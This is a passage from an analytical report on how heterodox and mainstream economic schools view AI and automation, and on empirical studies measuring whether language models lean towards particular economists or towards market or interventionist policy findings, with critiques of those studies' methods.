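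In Kliman's example, the same owner earns 25% if profit is counted in goods and 15% if it is counted in labour time, because prices fall by 8% per period (1.25 × 0.92 = 1.15). According to *Two Concepts of Value, Two Rates of Profit, Two Laws of Motion*, which defends Kliman's side, Duncan Foley and David Laibman still hold that the theorem is true. A language model that presents Okishio's theorem as settling the question leaves out an ongoing dispute among Marxians, and one that presents the falling rate of profit as an established law leaves out the theorem.

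Marxians have applied the argument to AI. Song (2026), in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*, multiplies the surplus per worker by the number of workers who remain, the same calculation that gives 180 in the workshop example. Song concludes that the profit rate tends to zero if AGI replaces nearly everyone and no new fields of work appear, which follows almost directly from the assumption that AGI creates no new value. Ross (2023), in *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, defends this assumption by arguing that if a robot's products sold for more than the robot cost, competitors would build more robots until the gap closed. A neoclassical economist could reply that the price must still cover interest on the money invested in the robot, or nobody would build one.

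The economist Branko Milanovic, in *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism*, explains how a fully automated sector could remain profitable. In a simple example, the automated sector advances 1,000 in capital and employs nobody, while a care sector advances 300 for materials and 700 for wages and produces a surplus of 300. Competition equalises the profit rate at 15%, so the automated sector receives 150 of the surplus that care workers produced. Profits hold up as long as demand for human work also grows.

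In Marx's theory, as Liu's *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?* presents it, displaced workers form a "reserve army" that competes for jobs and pushes wages down. Cheap labour then gives employers less reason to automate, and jobs return, though often for other people and on worse terms. Marx therefore did not predict permanent mass unemployment either, and a Marxian answer about AI that predicts only a jobless future misses part of the theory.

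### Who buys the chairs?

Post-Keynesians ask whether people will buy what the machine makes. If the workshop's sales, net of materials, stay at 1,000 while wages fall from 700 to 420, the wage share drops from 70% to 42%. But sales may fall too, because workers who lose wages have less to spend.

In the one-workshop economy, where workers spend all their wages and owners save half their profits, moving 280 from wages to profits cuts workers' spending by 280 and raises owners' spending by 140. Investment must then rise by 140, from 150 to 290, to keep sales at 1,000. If investment stays at 150, profits remain at 300. Since profits are now 58% of output, output falls to 517, and the workshop needs only about three workers.

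An economy is wage-led if a lower wage share reduces total demand, and profit-led if it increases demand by prompting enough extra investment or exports. Automation brings some investment, at least for a while, because the machines have to be built. A country whose goods become cheaper can also make up for lost demand by exporting more, but not all countries can do this at once. The same machine could therefore eliminate jobs in one country and create them in another.

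Re-employing all ten workers at the old wage requires output of 1,667, the same figure as in the task model. Neoclassical economists ask whether the machine saves enough to raise output that far, while post-Keynesians ask whether spending will grow enough. For spending to reach that level in the one-workshop economy, investment would have to be about 483, more than three times the original amount.

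Milanovic argues that a fully automated economy would have too few buyers, because nobody would earn wages, and that the profit rate would fall to zero or close to it. A reader replied on the same page with Kalecki's point that profits equal investment plus what capitalists consume. In the workshop economy, that is 150 plus 150, so profits would still be 300 if nobody earned a wage, although the owners would be producing only for one another.

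In *Capitalism, Class Relations, and the Role of the State*, Raghavendra (2026) gives a Kaleckian account of AI that covers more than demand. Raghavendra treats AI as an extension of the finance-led capitalism of the 1990s, and argues that limits on labour and resources could destabilise class relations and the legitimacy of democratic capitalism. Universal basic income might then help maintain political support. A post-Keynesian answer about AI can therefore be mainly about class and the state.

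An answer about weak demand need not be post-Keynesian. In a mainstream model by the economist Luca Fornaro, AI can cause a slump by shifting income away from workers, who spend most of what they earn. The central bank can turn the slump into a boom by cutting interest rates, unless they are already close to zero. *Artificial Intelligence, Jobs, Inequality and Productivity* (Gries and Naudé, 2018) also adds demand to a standard growth model. Readers can tell the framings apart by checking whether the answer treats weak demand as temporary or as determining employment even in the long run.

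### What the four workers do next

Austrians see the four displaced workers as a resource whose best use nobody yet knows. Entrepreneurs use prices to look for it. If interest is 10%, an upholsterer who expects a worker's output to sell for 66 in a year can offer up to 60 today. A worker who holds out for 70 has to wait until someone thinks of a use that would bring in 77 in a year.

This extends an older argument that machines create jobs elsewhere because cheaper goods leave buyers with more to spend. Liu traces it to Jean-Baptiste Say and the early David Ricardo. Ricardo later changed his mind, reasoning that owners can keep the gains without hiring anyone, and wrote that workers' fear of machinery "is not founded on prejudice and error". An Austrian would answer that owners' savings finance other production, including making machines. Post-Keynesians deny that saving automatically becomes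 investment, so the two schools disagree about this mechanism as well as about policy.

Interest rates also affect which machines owners buy. A machine that costs 700 and saves 100 a year for ten years is worth buying at 5% interest, when the savings are worth 772 today, but not at 10%, when they are worth 614. Austrians argue that if central banks hold interest below the level that savers' time preference would produce, firms start long projects that they later have to abandon. An Austrian sceptical of AI spending would first ask whether cheap credit was driving it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*, a Marxian reading, also describes AI investment as dependent on credit and uncertain of profit, but attributes this to too much capital competing for too little surplus value.

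The Austrian account is weakest on timing. If displaced workers stay unemployed for years, an Austrian can blame minimum wages, licensing rules or the search for better offers. The account becomes testable when Austrians use it to predict a difference, for example that displaced workers find jobs sooner where wages can fall and anyone may enter a trade.

### Who decides what the machine is for?

Institutionalists say the machine's effect depends on who owns it and on the rules of the workplace. If the owner controls the workshop, four of the ten workers lose their jobs and the other six work ten hours a day. If the workers leased the workshop, as in the earlier example of property law, all ten could keep their jobs with the same machine by sharing those 60 hours of work, at six hours a day each.

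Institutionalists also ask why engineers build one technology rather than another. In *Rethinking the economics of AI*, Spencer (2026) argues for a revived political economy that overlaps with the institutionalist view, without using that label. Spencer says neoclassical economists assume that employers choose technology for efficiency, and so overlook that employers can also use it to deskill workers and weaken their position. AI has already helped create low-paid, closely monitored jobs in the gig economy. If profit and control in the workplace remain the aims, better AI will not necessarily improve work.

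Marxians who study the labour process make a similar argument. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026), a review of their work, cites a study by Holm and Lorenz in which AI that gives orders to workers reduced their autonomy at every skill level. This supports the claim that technology can shift control, but it does not establish that employers chose the technology for that reason, since a system that gives orders may also be cheaper. To separate the two motives, researchers would need cases where employers chose the more controlling technology even though it cost more.

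Mainstream economists have moved towards part of this view. Spencer notes that Acemoglu and Simon Johnson want society to steer technology away from automation and towards meaningful work. He objects that they now treat work as almost always good for people and neglect shorter hours, which earlier economists saw as a main benefit of machines. An institutionalist answer to a question about AI might therefore begin with working time and never mention job losses.

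### Which predictions data could separate

A fall in labour's share of income after automation would do little to show which school is right, because the task model, a higher mark-up, a higher rate of exploitation and weaker unions could each explain it. Better tests hold one explanation constant while another varies, for example by comparing firms that install the same machine under different bargaining rules. But a neoclassical economist could still attribute a difference between these firms to monopsony, so the results would count against particular versions of a theory more often than against a whole school.

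| School | Asks first | Expects from automation | Evidence that would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neoclassical | Which tasks does the machine take, and how much does it save? | Wages rise if savings and new tasks outweigh displacement | Wage effects unrelated to cost savings or new tasks |
| Marxian | What happens to the labour that produces surplus value? | Pressure on wages and working conditions, and a falling profit rate unless exploitation rises or new fields of labour open | A steady or rising profit rate over decades as capital per worker grows and the rate of exploitation stays constant |
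| Post-Keynesian | Who will buy the output? | Job losses in wage-led economies unless investment or public spending fills the gap | Equally quick re-employment whether total demand is weak or strong |
| Austrian | What new uses will entrepreneurs find for the workers? | Re-employment as prices adjust, and losses on machines bought with artificially cheap credit | No faster re-employment where wages and entry to trades are freer |
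| Institutionalist | Who owns the machine, and who sets the rules? | Different outcomes from the same machine under different rules | Similar pay, hours and job losses whatever the ownership and bargaining rules |

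## Do models side with mainstream economists?

In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, Iazdi tested the hypothesis that models give orthodox advice, meaning advice close to the dominant neoclassical approach, and found no consistent lean either way. One might expect orthodox advice because mainstream economics fills most of the textbooks and journals that models learn from.

### Brazilian economists judge ChatGPT

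Iazdi asked ChatGPT about three areas of Brazilian policy: whether the central bank's interest rate was too high, whether to change income tax and whether the tax system was fair, and how a finance minister should reduce inequality. Iazdi turned the replies into three statements for a questionnaire and took two more from public remarks by Paulo Guedes, a former economy minister with a reputation for orthodoxy, and Fernando Haddad, the finance minister at the time, whose views are nearer the centre or heterodox.

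Economists in Brazilian graduate programmes rated each statement from 0 (extremely orthodox) to 10 (extremely heterodox) without knowing where it came from. They then rated themselves on the same scale. The final sample had 83 professors and graduate students, most of whom rated themselves 8, 9 or 10.

| Statement | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| Guedes | 1.2 |
| ChatGPT on interest rates | 3.6 |
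| ChatGPT on tax | 4.9 |
| ChatGPT on inequality | 5.7 |
| Haddad | 6.4 |

ChatGPT's three statements average 4.8, close to the midpoint, but an answer can score near the midpoint because it takes no position. On tax, ChatGPT listed the benefits and drawbacks of raising and lowering rates without choosing. It did not choose on interest rates either, yet the economists rated that statement as orthodox, probably because ChatGPT framed controlling inflation as the main purpose of the interest rate.

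The inequality statement's recommendations included better education, higher taxes on large incomes, infrastructure, microcredit and help for entrepreneurs. In their written comments, some raters equated heterodox economics with more government intervention, so they would have had reason to rate this list as heterodox. But a neoclassical economist could defend every item on it. The scale therefore mixes a policy position with a way of explaining the economy.

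Iazdi also estimated how ratings varied with the rater's own position, using the 67 economists who rated Haddad at least three points more heterodox than Guedes. The fitted line is:

average rating of ChatGPT = 3.83 + 0.168 × rater's own position

The line predicts that a rater at 9 would give ChatGPT a score of 5.3 and a rater at 2 would give it 4.2. It crosses the midpoint for raters at about 7, so a mostly orthodox panel would probably have called the same three statements slightly orthodox. But a rater's own position accounts for only 9% of the variation in scores, and the sample included few orthodox economists. Raters at 10 also tended to give lower scores than the line predicts, perhaps because anything short of their own view looked orthodox to them, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

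Iazdi acknowledges that three topics are too few to rule out a bias. The answers also came from an early version of ChatGPT, so the study's method is now more useful than its conclusion.

*Revealed Preferences*, a 2024 working paper from the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, examines ChatGPT's opinions on economic issues and on the economics profession, rather than its policy advice. It cites a long series of surveys that measure how much economists agree, including one by Alston, Kearl and Vaughan (1992). In such surveys, economists respond to short propositions, so researchers can compare their answers directly with a model's, without having to judge whether a paragraph sounds heterodox.

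### Fifteen models and 885 propositions

*Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) makes the largest comparison of this kind. It uses polls from the Kent A. Clark Center at the University of Chicago, which regularly asks prominent academic economists whether they agree with a proposition and how confident they are. In one poll, for example, William Nordhaus of Yale disagreed with a confidence of 7 out of 10, and Jonathan Levin of Stanford agreed with a confidence of 2.

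The data cover 885 propositions and 45,983 responses from 179 economists between November 2011 and January 2026. Gürdal and Torul put the same propositions to 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, from older ones such as GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They told each model that it was an expert academic economist answering a question from this poll. The model had to choose one of five answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", give its reasoning in one or two sentences and state its confidence.

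The main measure is how often a model picks the panel's most common answer. Grok 4.1 did so least often, on 45.2% of propositions, and Gemini 3.0 Flash most often, on 64.6%. The economists themselves gave the most common answer 52.4% of the time, so 13 of the 15 models agreed with the panel more often than a typical member did.

Many of the misses were small. The models match on 78% to 97% of propositions if an answer one step away also counts. Part of the shortfall is stylistic, because models almost never chose "strongly agree" (0.1% of answers, against 13.1% for economists). A model that answers "agree" when most of the panel answered "strongly agree" counts as wrong, although it is on the same side. But "agree" is also the economists' most common answer, so a program that always answered "agree" would score well above zero too.

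The gap between the models and the economists also varied by field. On health, education and welfare, the models agreed with 72% of propositions, while economists agreed with 40%. In macroeconomics and international economics, the models disagreed with propositions about twice as often as the economists did. Every model did worse on propositions about what somebody should do than on propositions about what is the case, by 2.7 to 15.6 percentage points.

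Unlike the economists, a model may have seen the panel's votes before answering, because the votes are public and could be in its training data. Gürdal and Torul check this by comparing a model's errors on propositions published just before and just after its training data ends. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the average error jumps by 0.21 points on the five-point scale (p = 0.028), which suggests that it relied partly on memory. They find no such jump for Claude 3 Haiku. They also left optional reasoning modes off, so a model that works through the question at length might answer differently.

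### Propositions that divide economists

Models match the panel less often on recent propositions. Gürdal and Torul show that this is mostly because economists disagree more about them. They measure how far the models' answers are, on average, from the panel's most common answer. This distance grows by 0.43 points when the standard deviation of the economists' votes rises by one point, and by 0.008 points for each additional percentage point of economists who choose "uncertain". Controlling for both shrinks the trend over time by about three-quarters, and it is no longer statistically significant.

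Some of this is arithmetic rather than a failure of reasoning on hard questions. An economist drawn at random from the panel matches the most common answer 80% of the time when 80% of the panel give it, and 40% of the time when only 40% do, without being any worse at economics. Gürdal and Torul acknowledge that on divided propositions, their measure does not separate agreeing with the largest group from being right.

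It matters more to a user whether the model signals that economists are divided. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "uncertain" on about a third of propositions, and more often where the panel was split. Grok 4.1 gave that answer on less than 1%, however divided the panel was. The models' average confidence was 7.5 out of 10, against 5.8 for economists. In some groups of contested propositions, accuracy fell below 40% while confidence stayed high.

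### What the "Freshwater bias" is

Gürdal and Torul then ask which economists the models agree with. They use an old distinction between "Freshwater" economists, who tend to trust markets, and "Saltwater" economists, who see more need for government to correct them. The names refer to the Great Lakes and the coasts. In the study, the Freshwater institutions are Chicago and the Hoover Institution, and the Saltwater ones are Harvard, MIT and Berkeley.

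For each model, they look at every response by every economist and record whether the model gave the same answer. In simplified form, their regression is:

chance of a match = baseline for the question + a × Nobel laureate + b × Saltwater + c × Freshwater

The baseline for each question, called a fixed effect, limits the comparison to economists who answered the same question. A model therefore doesn't score higher on agreement with Freshwater economists merely because they answered easier questions.

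Suppose a model agrees with a proposition, and so do 50% of Freshwater economists, 45% of Saltwater economists and 40% of everyone else, such as economists at Yale and Princeton. Each school's premium compares it with everyone else, so the Freshwater premium is 10 points and the Saltwater premium is 5. To learn whether the model is closer to Chicago than to Harvard, one has to subtract one premium from the other.

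Gürdal and Torul report that 13 of 15 models show a statistically significant Freshwater premium relative to unaffiliated economists. In their introduction, they take this to mean that the models align more readily with market-oriented economists than with interventionist ones. That conclusion depends on comparing the Freshwater premium with the Saltwater premium, and the Freshwater premium is larger in only 10 of the 15 models. If each model were equally likely to lean either way, 10 or more would favour Freshwater about 15% of the time, and more often if models tend to lean together.

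| Model | Saltwater premium (points) | Freshwater premium (points) | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.89 | 1.80 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.33 | 1.61 | +0.28 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 1.04 | 2.24 | +1.20 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.49 | 1.77 | +1.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.85 | 3.78 | +1.93 |

These differences are small. Of the five models, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a difference more than twice its standard error, assuming that the two estimates for each model are independent, which is only a rough approximation.

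Models may also match Freshwater economists more often because those economists vote with the majority slightly more often than others do. Models tend to give the panel's most common answer, so they will match any group that often votes with the majority, even if they don't favor its ideas. Gürdal and Torul use this reasoning to explain why all 15 models are less likely to match economists who report high confidence. They suggest that very confident economists often hold minority views. Adding each economist's agreement with the majority to the regression would show how much of the Freshwater difference remains.

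Abstentions could have a similar effect. About 18% of the 45,983 responses are abstentions or "no opinion", and the regression includes all of them, so they seem to count as mismatches. A group that abstains less would then appear closer to every model.

The same caution applies to the finding that models match US economists more often than European ones, by 3.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two panels had only one proposition in common, so the gap may come from differences between the questions rather than between the economists.

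### Turning reasoning into votes

Gürdal and Torul find that the models' written reasoning leans the opposite way from their votes. (In the abstract, the Freshwater bias is in the reasoning, but in the results it is in the votes.) To compare reasoning with votes, they had to convert sentences into numbers.

They first had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write five reference statements for each proposition, one typical justification for each possible answer. An OpenAI program then converted these statements and the models' own explanations into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Finally, they measured how similar each explanation was to each reference statement and turned the similarities into weights that add up to 100%. The weight of a reference statement with similarity s is proportional to exp(s/0.01).

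Dividing by 0.01 magnifies small differences. Suppose an explanation has a similarity of 0.80 to the "agree" statement, 0.79 to "strongly agree" and 0.75 to each of the others. The weights are then 72% for "agree", 27% for "strongly agree" and about 0.5% for each of the rest. With the answers numbered from 1 to 5, the vote implied by the reasoning is the weighted average, 4.24.

Votes obtained this way are much more extreme than the ones the models cast. "Strongly agree" gets 22% of the weight, although models chose it 0.1% of the time. Gürdal and Torul suggest that training to sound neutral makes the models' votes more moderate than their reasoning. That is possible, but the method may also be inaccurate. The implied votes differ from the models' own votes by 0.6 to 0.9 points on average, and they match the panel's most common answer only 29% to 38% of the time. An embedding may place sentences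 on opposite sides of a question close together because they can share most of their words. The panel's economists often add written comments to their votes, so researchers could check whether the method recovers an economist's vote from the comment.

To find out whose reasoning the models' answers resembled, Gürdal and Torul had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play three economists: Daron Acemoglu of MIT, Emmanuel Saez of Berkeley and John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution. Claude wrote a justification for each of them on all 885 propositions, and the same embedding method converted the justifications into votes. The votes of the simulated Acemoglu and Cochrane differed by at least two points on 346 propositions. On these, 14 of the 15 models were closer to the simulated Acemoglu, and only Grok 4.1 was slightly closer to the simulated Cochrane. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 leaned furthest toward the simulated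 Acemoglu. They were closer to him on roughly 55% of the propositions and to the simulated Cochrane on about 30%.

The result is hard to interpret because Claude wrote the reference statements and all three simulated economists, and three of the 15 models tested are Claude models. Gürdal and Torul acknowledge that the reference statements may favour the Claude models. The simulated economists raise a further problem, because the test measures distance from Claude's version of Cochrane. If Claude gave Cochrane more emphatic opinions than Acemoglu, even a model with no lean would look closer to Acemoglu. For example, if the simulated Acemoglu is at 4 and the simulated Cochrane at 1, a model at the midpoint of 3 is one point from Acemoglu and two from Cochrane. Saez votes on the real panel, so at least his simulated answers could be compared with his actual ones.

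Gürdal and Torul conclude that models may reason like Saltwater economists while voting like Freshwater ones. Their evidence does not establish this, because the Freshwater result compares models' votes with those of real economists on all the propositions, while the Acemoglu result compares models' reasoning with that of simulated economists on only the 346 propositions where the simulations clash. Over the whole set of propositions, the models' reasoning is almost equally far from all three simulated economists (1.10 points from Acemoglu, 1.12 from Saez and 1.16 from Cochrane). Another comparison, of each model's votes with those of individual real economists, also complicates their conclusion. Raj Chetty of Harvard had the most closely correlated votes for eight of the 15 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which has the largest Freshwater premium of the five models in the table.

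### Models agree with one another

The study found a much larger effect in how similar the models are to each other. Two models chose the same answer on 69% of propositions on average, while two economists did so on 39%. The gap remains on the most contested third of propositions, where the figures are 61% and 31%. Two models from the same company matched only slightly more often (71%) than two from different companies (69%).

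Some of this agreement comes from the models' narrow use of the scale. Models answer "agree" 60% of the time and almost never use the extremes, so two models answering at random in these proportions would give the same answer to about 44% of propositions. Two economists answering at random in their own proportions, leaving out abstentions, would do so for about 28%. Agreement is therefore about 25 points above chance for models and about 11 for economists. The correlation between votes, which depends less on how much of the scale people use, is also higher for pairs of models (0.65) than for pairs of economists (0.37).

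Different companies' models will probably disagree less about a tariff than several economists would. The models' explanations may differ more than their votes do. Agreement between models fell only from 72% on the propositions of 2011–2018 to 66% on those of 2024–2026, but the embeddings of their explanations spread much further apart. This spread would be useful for comparing schools, since schools differ most in their explanations. But embeddings also reflect wording, so the models could be citing different causes or describing the same cause in different words.

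### Chicago against Harvard is a dispute within the mainstream

The panel represents the mainstream well, as this report uses the term. Harvard, Chicago, Stanford, Yale and MIT supply the most members. Freshwater and Saltwater economists disagree about how often markets fail and how well governments repair them, but they publish in the same journals and share most of their methods. Neither camp represents Marxian, post-Keynesian, Austrian or institutionalist economics. A model's answers could shift from Freshwater to Saltwater positions without mentioning surplus value, effective demand, entrepreneurial judgement or working rules.

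Even if the panel included economists from these schools, their votes would be a poor way to identify which school each belonged to. Votes record only conclusions, and economists from different schools can expect the same effect on jobs for different reasons, as with the law that raised the workshop's wage.

The prompt is another limitation. Gürdal and Torul told every model to answer as an expert academic economist and named the poll, so the models may have predicted what that panel would say. High agreement therefore shows that models know mainstream opinion well enough to reproduce it, but not how they would answer somebody who simply asked why nurses earn less than bankers.

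Other recent tests draw similar contrasts. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) studies how fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) changes a model's ideology. Its economics prompt lists Joseph Stiglitz, Thomas Piketty, Saez and David Autor as left-leaning economists and Milton Friedman, Cochrane, Casey Mulligan and Edward Prescott as right-leaning ones. The left-leaning side emphasises externalities and market power, and the right-leaning side emphasises incentives and government failure. Both are recognisable positions within mainstream economics. Tests of causal judgement, such as *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026), contrast intervention with markets.

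Work that does mention heterodox economics does not test whether models side with the mainstream. *Economics Education under Algorithmic Power* (Hlaimi and Maloney, 2026) draws on heterodox and pluralist writing to warn that AI may amplify "theoretical monocultures" in teaching, but it makes an argument about education and does not measure models. In a 2026 experiment by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall with Alex Imas and Jeremy Nguyen, AI agents did repetitive work under increasingly harsh conditions. ThePrint reports that the agents "turned to Marxism", complaining about inequality and demanding collective bargaining rights. These complaints concern the agents' own treatment, and an institutionalist or a mainstream labour economist could make them too, so they do not show whether a model would explain a wage by the value of labour-power.

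As of early December 2026, no published test appears to name the Marxian, post-Keynesian, Austrian and institutionalist schools and measure how models treat them. Gürdal and Torul's data could support a modest first test. The data include more than 13,000 short explanations that fifteen models gave for their answers to 885 propositions. Economists from the different schools could read a sample and record which causes each explanation cites. Because the prompt named a mainstream panel, finding no heterodox causes would be weak evidence that models default to neoclassical economics, while finding them regularly would be stronger evidence that they don't.

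## Do models' judgements of policy lean towards markets or towards government?

Most tested models predict the effects of policy more accurately when the published evidence supports the case for government intervention than when it supports the case for markets. The main evidence comes from questions about cause and effect, rather than from the opinion polls that Gürdal and Torul used. Researchers tell a model where and when something changed, such as a tax or a minimum wage, and ask it to predict whether an outcome rose or fell. They then compare the prediction with a published study's finding.

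### Findings that divide the two sides

The questions come from a collection of findings in *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built it from working papers of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organisation, using only those later published in five leading economics journals or three leading finance journals. A language model read each paper three times, and they kept a cause and its outcome if the model identified the pair in at least two readings. Three other models then scored the results for quality, and the researchers dropped the 27% that scored too low. This left 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers. Three economics professors checked a sample and approved 87% of the findings that had passed the quality filter, so about 13% of the "correct answers" might not satisfy an economist.

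Each finding has one of four labels: a significant increase, a significant decrease, no significant effect, or mixed effects. Lee and colleagues report that models correctly labelled 78% of increases and 64% of decreases, but only 35% of mixed effects and 19% of findings of no effect.

*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, by an overlapping team, looked for findings on which supporters of markets and supporters of intervention would have expected different results. The two sides would disagree about the effect of a minimum wage on employment, for example, but not about the effect of an oil price shock on inflation. The team asked four models (a GPT, a Claude, a Qwen and a Grok) what each side would expect, without showing them the published result. If at least three models gave usable answers, the team used the majority answer for each side. The two sides' expectations differed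 on 1,056 findings, about 10% of the total.

The published result matched one side's expectation in 878 of these, the interventionist side's in 507 and the market side's in 371. The other 178 matched neither, for example because one side expected a rise, the other expected a fall and the study found no significant effect.

Two economics professors reviewed 126 of the classifications. One accepted about 94% of them and the other about 98%. But they only had to say yes or no to a label they could see, and people readily accept a plausible label. Asking economists to write the expectations themselves would have been a stricter check. The four model families that produced the labels also account for most of the models tested, so if models share a caricature of what market supporters believe, the labels contain it too.

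### Measuring the lean

The first measure is the accuracy gap:

accuracy gap = accuracy when the finding suits intervention − accuracy when it suits markets

If a model correctly answers 75 of 100 interventionist questions and 60 of 100 market questions, its accuracy gap is +15 percentage points.

The second measure looks only at the model's mistakes:

directional error = 100 × (errors that suit intervention − errors that suit markets) / all errors

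The model in the example made 25 mistakes on the interventionist findings and 40 on the market ones. Suppose 15 of the 25 gave the answer market supporters expect, 28 of the 40 gave the answer interventionists expect, and the rest matched neither side's expectations. The directional error is 100 × (28 − 15)/65, or +20.

With the real findings, zero is not the neutral score on this second measure. There are 507 interventionist findings and 371 market ones, so a model that is equally accurate on both makes more mistakes on the interventionist ones, which are the mistakes that can favour markets. If every mistake gave the other side's answer, such a model would score 100 × (371 − 507)/878, or −15.5. A model can therefore score near zero and still lean interventionist.

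The researchers tested 20 models. Thirteen were closed, meaning users can reach them only through a company's service, and seven were open, meaning anyone can download them. Seventeen of the 20 had a positive accuracy gap.

| Model | Accuracy when the finding suits intervention | Accuracy when it suits markets | Accuracy gap (points) | Directional error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3-8B | 75.5% | 55.3% | +20.3 | +16.9 |
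| GPT-4o mini | 65.5% | 48.2% | +17.2 | +6.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4% | 64.2% | +10.2 | +0.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 77.1% | 75.5% | +1.6 | −3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% | −0.4 | −7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6% | 69.5% | −0.9 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% | −3.3 | −10.2 |
| Average of closed models | 72.5% | 64.1% | +8.5 | +2.3 |
| Average of open models | 66.1% | 51.9% | +14.2 | +7.3 |

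(The researchers calculated the gaps before rounding.) The most recent models in the study tend to be closest to zero or lean slightly towards markets, so the averages describe older models better than newer ones.

The gap also varies by subject. It is 20.2 points for health and 14.7 for welfare and redistribution, but 1.0 for trade. The trade figure comes from 38 findings. If half of them suited each side, a single finding that every model got wrong would move the gap by about five points.

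Models did worse on contested findings than on others. Closed models got 61% of the contested findings right, compared with 75% of the rest. But this gap is a poor measure of how much ideology affects their accuracy. Most of it comes from the 178 contested findings that matched neither side, and models are bad at predicting null and mixed results regardless of politics. Closed models averaged 69% on the 878 findings that matched one side, which implies that they got only about a fifth of the 178 right.

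### Are the market findings just harder?

To check this, the researchers had GPT-5 mini rate the difficulty of each finding from 1 to 5. They then paired interventionist findings with market findings that had the same subject and rating, giving 352 of each. The average gap across the 20 models fell only from 10.5 to 9.5 points. With the two sides equal in size, the number of models with a positive directional error rose from 15 to 18, as one would expect if the earlier imbalance had made the lean look smaller.

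The difficulty ratings are imperfect because GPT-5 mini was given the published answer when it made them, and it has a 9.7-point gap itself. If it rated market results as harder because it would not have predicted them, matching on its ratings would hide some of the lean.

Models recognise increases more easily than decreases, so they would also appear to favour intervention if interventionist findings were more often increases. The researchers controlled for this in a regression, along with difficulty, subject and model, and the odds of a correct answer were still about 50% higher for interventionist findings. But the researchers treated each finding as independent, and the full collection has about four per paper, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than they report.

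*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) gives weak evidence against the explanation that market results are simply less intuitive. It tested four models on 40 well-known policy studies, some with results that most people would not expect. Across the questions that asked for the direction of an effect, accuracy was 69% for counter-intuitive results and 68% for obvious ones. Models were right only 39% of the time, however, about a study in which fining parents who collected their children late from daycare made lateness more common. The evidence is weak because the three people who checked which results were intuitive agreed only modestly with one another.

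Rewording the question made little difference. With five alternative prompts, including one that mentioned the market view first, the gap stayed between 7.4 and 9.6 points for closed models and between 13.1 and 14.6 for open ones.

The researchers also tried to steer models by first showing them one example, a finding from a similar field that favoured either intervention or markets. If models copied the example's lean, an interventionist example would improve accuracy on interventionist findings and reduce it on market ones. Closed models were 4.0 points more accurate on interventionist findings after an interventionist example than after a market one, but their accuracy on market findings was almost the same after either. Claude Opus 4.6 was 11.2 points more accurate on market findings after an interventionist example than after a market one. Different examples came with different questions,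 so some of this variation may not be due to steering.

Examples can influence models strongly when they are closely related to the question. Lee and colleagues gave models the result of a study on the same or a comparable relationship in another setting. When that result differed from the correct answer, models' accuracy was 11.5 points lower than with no example. The steering examples were related to the question only by field, so their failure does not show that the lean is hard to shift.

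### A model that plays the odds

Both measures use the published result as the correct answer. The published results favour the interventionist expectation 58 to 42, and a model could show an accuracy gap just because it has learned this imbalance.

Suppose a model knows the answer to 40% of the 878 questions and guesses the rest. From reading economics papers, it has picked up that the interventionist expectation turns out right 57.7% of the time, so it guesses that answer 57.7% of the time. Its accuracy will be:

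- on interventionist findings, 40% + 60% × 0.577 = 74.6%
- on market findings, 40% + 60% × 0.423 = 65.4%

The gap is 9.2 points, slightly more than the closed models' average, although the model has no bias for or against government. If a fifth of its guesses were "no effect" or "mixed", the gap would still be 7.4 points.

The real models' answers are consistent with this explanation. Of the predictions that agreed with one side's expectation, 59.5% were interventionist, close to the 57.7% in the published results. Matching questions by difficulty doesn't rule out the explanation either, because a model guesses the same way whichever questions the researchers keep.

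Using a base rate like this is often good forecasting, but it gives worse answers to users who ask about a case where the market view is right. The base rate may also be misleading because, as the researchers acknowledge, the published record depends on which questions economists study and which results journals accept. If journals were more likely to publish surprising evidence that an intervention had backfired, a model with an accurate view of typical interventions would fail to predict those results and look biased towards government.

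Base rates cannot fully explain the gaps, because the gaps differ widely between models with similar accuracy. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 were each right on about 70% of the 878 findings, but their gaps are +10.2 and −3.3, even though both probably learned from much the same economics literature.

The two explanations lead to different predictions in any subject where published results usually favour markets. A model that guesses the more common result should be more accurate on pro-market findings there, while a model that favours intervention should still be more accurate on interventionist ones. The researchers could test this with the data they already have.

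### What models want from a policy

A model can also lean by giving more weight to some outcomes than others. Chupilkin (2025), in *Left Leaning Models*, studied this with a conjoint experiment, a survey method that varies several features of a proposal at once to measure how much each one matters. GPT-4o mini played a minister or central banker deciding whether to adopt a policy, and scored the policy from 0 to 100. The five policies were a fiscal stimulus, an interest-rate decision, freer trade, a tax reform and a regulatory reform. Each came with forecasts for seven outcomes, and each forecast had two possible values, such as inflation of 2% or 5%. This made 128 combinations per policy, or 640 in total, and Chupilkin ran each one 100 times.

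Since every combination appears equally often, the weight of an outcome is the difference between two averages. Policies with low unemployment scored 69 on average and those with high unemployment scored 53, so unemployment has a weight of about 16 points. Chupilkin then repeated the fiscal stimulus scenario with four more models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| Forecast | Change in GPT-4o mini's score, five policies | Change in five models' average score, fiscal stimulus |
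| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher unemployment | −15.9 | −26.0 |
| More environmental harm | −14.5 | −13.3 |
| Higher inequality | −14.3 | −13.1 |
| Higher risk of bank stress | −12.7 | −11.3 |
| Higher public debt | −9.0 | −10.4 |
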